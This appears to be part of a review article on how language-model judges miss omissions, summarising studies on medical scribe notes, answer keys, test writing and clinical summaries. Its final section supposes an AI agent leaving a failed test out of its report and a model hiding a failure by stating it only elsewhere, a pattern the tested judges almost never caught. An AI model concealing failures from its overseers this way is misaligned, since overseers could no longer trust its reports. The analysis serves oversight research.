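It would be easy to test, because a program can produce any number of original and edited texts with correct answers. Researchers could train a small open model on equal numbers of insertions and omissions, then test it on new documents. If it learned both equally well, a lack of practice would be the likely cause of the 2025 results. If it mastered insertions but still missed omissions, even with the copy placed first, that would be much better evidence for the attention explanation than the placeholder experiment.

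## Omissions in reviewing and grading

Language models often miss omissions when they review a text, even when they are good at spotting false statements. Researchers measured this in 2026 on medical notes and answer keys. The most promising remedy is to have the model list the facts a text should contain and then check for each one, but in the main study of medical notes, models using this method still missed most of the omissions.

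### From the benchmark to LLM judges

Fu and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on LLM judges, language models that grade or check texts, often the output of other models. A judge that marks an essay against a rubric, for example, has to notice which points the essay leaves out. Fu and colleagues think code review, legal reasoning and detecting misinformation also require noticing omissions.

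The weak point in this argument is that reviewers rarely have the complete original that AbsenceBench provides, and anyone who has it can compare the two texts with a diff program. Without an original, a reviewer has to look for semantic omissions, and AbsenceBench scores may not predict how well a model finds those. Neither Claude 4 Sonnet's near-perfect score on the poems nor the low scores from 2025 show whether the models tested would notice a missing side effect in a report on a drug trial.

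Grading against a rubric is a partial exception, since the rubric lists the points to look for. The grader still has to decide whether the essay makes each point, even if the wording differs from the rubric's, which a diff program can't do.

### Medical notes with a missing fact

Some doctors use AI scribes, programs that draft a medical note from a recording of the consultation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether an LLM judge notices when such a note leaves something out. The judge reads both the note and the transcript, which contains the missing fact. Because the transcript is a conversation, a line-by-line comparison would not reveal the gap. The study comes from Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and the team designed one of the two methods it recommends.

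The team first needed complete notes. Two public collections pair simulated consultations with reference notes, but each of the 98 notes the team checked differed from its transcript in at least one important way. The researchers therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, used other models to check the lists, and repaired the notes to match. They then made 500 pairs, each with an intact note and a copy containing one error. Of the copies, 298 are missing a fact and 202 contain a commission error (a false addition or alteration).

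The eight judge designs differed in three ways: whether they checked only for unsupported claims or also for missing information, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they used one answer or combined eight. All eight used the same GPT-family model, which had to answer without reasoning first.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the intact version, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. One design scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, for a result of about 0.585 (0.27 + 0.63/2).

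Across the eight designs, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for commission errors but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. When the team reran two designs on a Gemini model, discrimination was about 0.95 for commission errors and 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions.

In practice, a judge sees only one version of each note. In that setting, the best scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the intact ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The yes/no designs that asked about missing information flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the intact ones.

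Fox and colleagues tried several ways to improve the detection of omissions. Asking eight times instead of once raised paired discrimination for omissions by only 0.036 on average. Deleting an instruction in Composo's production judge that said omissions are not errors did not help. Telling the judge to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge flagged 12.1% of intact notes with either wording. The team also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Its improvements disappeared on new notes, where the two final prompts changed paired discrimination by +0.004 and −0.023.

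These failures apply to a judge that answers without reasoning. On a held-out subset of the notes, a large reasoning budget raised the result for one plain scoring prompt from 0.570 to 0.670. With a plain prompt, the Gemini model, which always reasons, flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and 0.9 to 3.6% of the intact notes. A strong model that reasons may therefore detect some omissions without any special method. Reasoning also made the GPT-family judge better at detecting commission errors, so the gap between omission and commission detection remained.

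### Listing the facts, then checking each one

What helped more was to replace the open question "Is anything missing?" with a series of narrow ones. Suppose a patient says she is allergic to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and the note leaves this out. The fact-by-fact check then works like this:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the important facts in it, about 39 on average. One of them is the allergy.
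2. Another model removes duplicate or unsupported facts and grades the rest by importance. It grades the allergy as critical.
3. A model looks for each fact in the note. For the allergy, the question is whether the note records that the patient is allergic to clindamycin, and the answer is no.
4. The system flags the note because a critical fact is absent, and names the fact.

In the third step, the list of facts from the transcript gives the model something specific to look for. Placeholders did the same in AbsenceBench, but a reviewer can't add them without already knowing where the gaps are. The reviewer doesn't need to know this to list the facts.

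The rule in the last step also affects how many notes with omissions are caught. If one fact in 38 is missing, the share of facts that the note covers falls by less than 3 percentage points. Intact notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, so this share is a poor way to tell them apart. On the held-out notes, a cutoff on the share caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions and the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%, both with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

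Giving the judge a list of facts raised paired discrimination only from 0.570 to 0.634 when it still returned a single score. Discrimination reached 0.786 when the judge gave a separate verdict on each fact.

A second method combines the listing and checking in one prompt. GEPA generated this prompt in an early search, but it worked well only once the model had room to reason. The judge scores the note out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. The table shows both methods' results on the full set of test notes.

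| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best plain scoring design | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best plain yes/no design | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Fact-by-fact check | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt costs about a tenth as much ($0.046 per note against $0.45), but it does not identify the missing fact. Its 36.9% detection rate comes from a majority vote over three runs. Individual runs caught 39 to 41% and wrongly flagged 6.2 to 9.8% of intact notes.

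A flag from the fact-by-fact check is therefore good evidence of an omission, but a pass is weak evidence that the note is complete. If half of all notes had an omission, about 90% of the flagged notes would have one, and so would 44% of the notes that passed.

Both methods fail when the note still mentions the deleted fact elsewhere. In 57 of the 293 omissions in the test set, the team deleted the main statement of a fact but left a second mention. For instance, the examination section might no longer record a finding that the doctor's conclusions still cite. The fact-by-fact check flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged 4, about as many as its false-alarm rate would predict. These notes are arguably not flawed, since a careful reader could still find the fact. Excluding them would raise the two detection rates to 31% and 44%.

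The fact-by-fact check may have had an advantage because it resembles the way the team built the benchmark. A cruder recipe with different prompts ranked the held-out pairs about as well, which is some evidence against such an advantage. An invented finding doesn't remove any fact from the note, so the check is worse than the plain designs at catching false statements and needs a second judge alongside it.

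Real notes were harder to judge. On 261 notes from three commercial scribes, the check flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of those in which an earlier audit had confirmed no errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. The audit may have missed omissions in some of the supposedly clean notes, so the true false-alarm rates could be lower. With a new cutoff, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

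### Answer keys and tests

Models have similar trouble with answer keys, so the problem is not specific to medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Qwen2.5 models of three sizes reviewed keys that listed the words with a given meaning. Some keys had two wrong words added and others had two correct words removed.

| Model | Wrong entries caught | Missing entries recovered | Additions proposed per correct key |
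|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest model recovered more of the missing words, but it also proposed about five times as many additions to keys that were already correct. Some of those additions may have been right, because the dictionary used for the keys lacks some synonyms.

Another test avoided this uncertainty. GPT-5.1 was given a list of 15 words, a mechanical rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key that was supposed to list every word that fits. It caught 94.3% of the wrong entries and 63.6% of the omissions, but it also proposed adding words to 54.4% of the correct keys and removing words from 64.0%. The researchers subtract these rates from the detection rates and conclude that they can't distinguish GPT-5.1's detection of omissions from its false alarms. This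 seems too harsh, because any addition to a correct key counts as a false alarm, while an omission counts as caught only if the model names the missing word. Still, GPT-5.1 was better at finding wrong entries than missing ones, even though the list contained every candidate word.

The researchers think models miss omissions because finding one requires some listing, and models are worse at listing all the correct answers than at judging a given one. On the word-rule task, Qwen2.5 models had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.77 (out of 1) when they judged one word at a time, but only 0.26 to 0.48 when they listed every word that fits. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 when judging and 0.67 when listing. With reasoning, it scored 0.98 on both, presumably because it could apply the rule to each word in turn.

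Reasoning helped less reliably when there was no compact rule to apply. The researchers also asked models to write tests for programming tasks, then ran the tests on programs known to be correct. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1's tests accepted 36% of these programs and Claude Opus 4.8's accepted 44%. On a smaller set of tasks, reasoning raised the figure for Opus from 49% to 79% but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

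The researchers found that most of one smaller model's tests expected the wrong output. This is a different fault from overlooking an omission, but anyone who uses such tests for grading will mark correct work as wrong. The researchers reduced wrongful rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less by first running the tests on a known correct program and discarding the suites that rejected it, but this left only 5–39% of the suites.

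### Deciding what a summary should contain

Listing facts is harder when the source, such as a hospital record, contains far more than belongs in the summary. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 hospital admissions to train and test a small model that predicts which sentences of a patient's record a clinician would cover in a summary. A language model then checks whether an AI-written summary covers each of the 100 highest-ranked sentences.

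Two clinicians reviewed the system's top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries, mixed with candidates from a second system that used a language model to judge importance. They did not know which system each candidate came from. At least one clinician confirmed 56% of the first system's candidates as meaningful omissions, compared with 33% of the second's. Both clinicians confirmed only 28% and 7% respectively, so even experts often disagree about what a summary needs. The records came from a single medical centre. The study measured how many of the flagged omissions were real, but not how many omissions the system missed, which would have required clinicians to read the full records.

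In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) change one named fact in the source, for example from "nearly three quarters" to "two thirds", and measure how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall if the summary states the fact and hardly change if the summary omits it.

On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method reached an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825. This is the chance that a random summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. But the method responds partly to wording. After the researchers corrected for harmless paraphrases, the AUROC of a simpler version fell from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62. Someone also has to choose the fact to check, so the method can't find an omission that nobody has thought of.

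### How people compare

Fu and colleagues describe the difficulty of noticing omissions as a bias specific to language models, but they report no human scores, so their benchmark can't show that people don't share it.

The closest comparison is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite. Physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in which the researchers had planted errors. They caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the objective errors. They worked without the source documents, so their detection rates can't be compared with those of judges that had the transcript.

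People can also have trouble with absence. People and animals learn more easily that the presence of a feature signals an outcome than that its absence does, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. The effect concerns learning a rule from many examples, while a reviewer checks one text. It makes a purely machine-specific bias less plausible, but it doesn't show how often human reviewers overlook omissions.

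### Using models to check other models

These studies measured how well models find omissions in medical notes, answer keys and summaries. Applying the results to other kinds of oversight requires extrapolation, more in some cases than in others.

Rubric grading needs the least extra help to catch omissions, because the rubric already lists what to check for. The results on medical notes suggest asking for a separate verdict on each point instead of one overall score. Separate verdicts don't help if the rubric is incomplete, which is a risk when a model writes it. A second model that reviews the rubric will probably be better at removing bad points than at adding missing ones. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a model trained with a model-written answer key as its reward ended up 1.9 points less accurate than one trained with the complete key, even though the model-written key contained 93%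 of the correct answers.

An AI agent's report on its own work is further from what the studies tested. If the agent's log records a failed test that its final report omits, a judge that reads both and looks for problems in general could easily miss the gap, since the log and report are like the transcript and the note. Listing the important events in the log and checking the report for each one should work better, but none of these studies tried it, and an agent's log can be much longer than a medical consultation. The studies did not test deliberate concealment either. A model hiding a failure could leave it out of the results but state it elsewhere in the report, and both methods for medical notes caught almost no omissions of that kind.

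In code review, a diff already shows which lines a change deletes. It is harder to notice that needed code, such as a check for invalid input, was never written. A reviewer could list the requirements in the specification and look for the code that meets each one. No study here tested this method. The experiments with model-written tests suggest a risk, because some of those tests enforced requirements that the specification did not contain.
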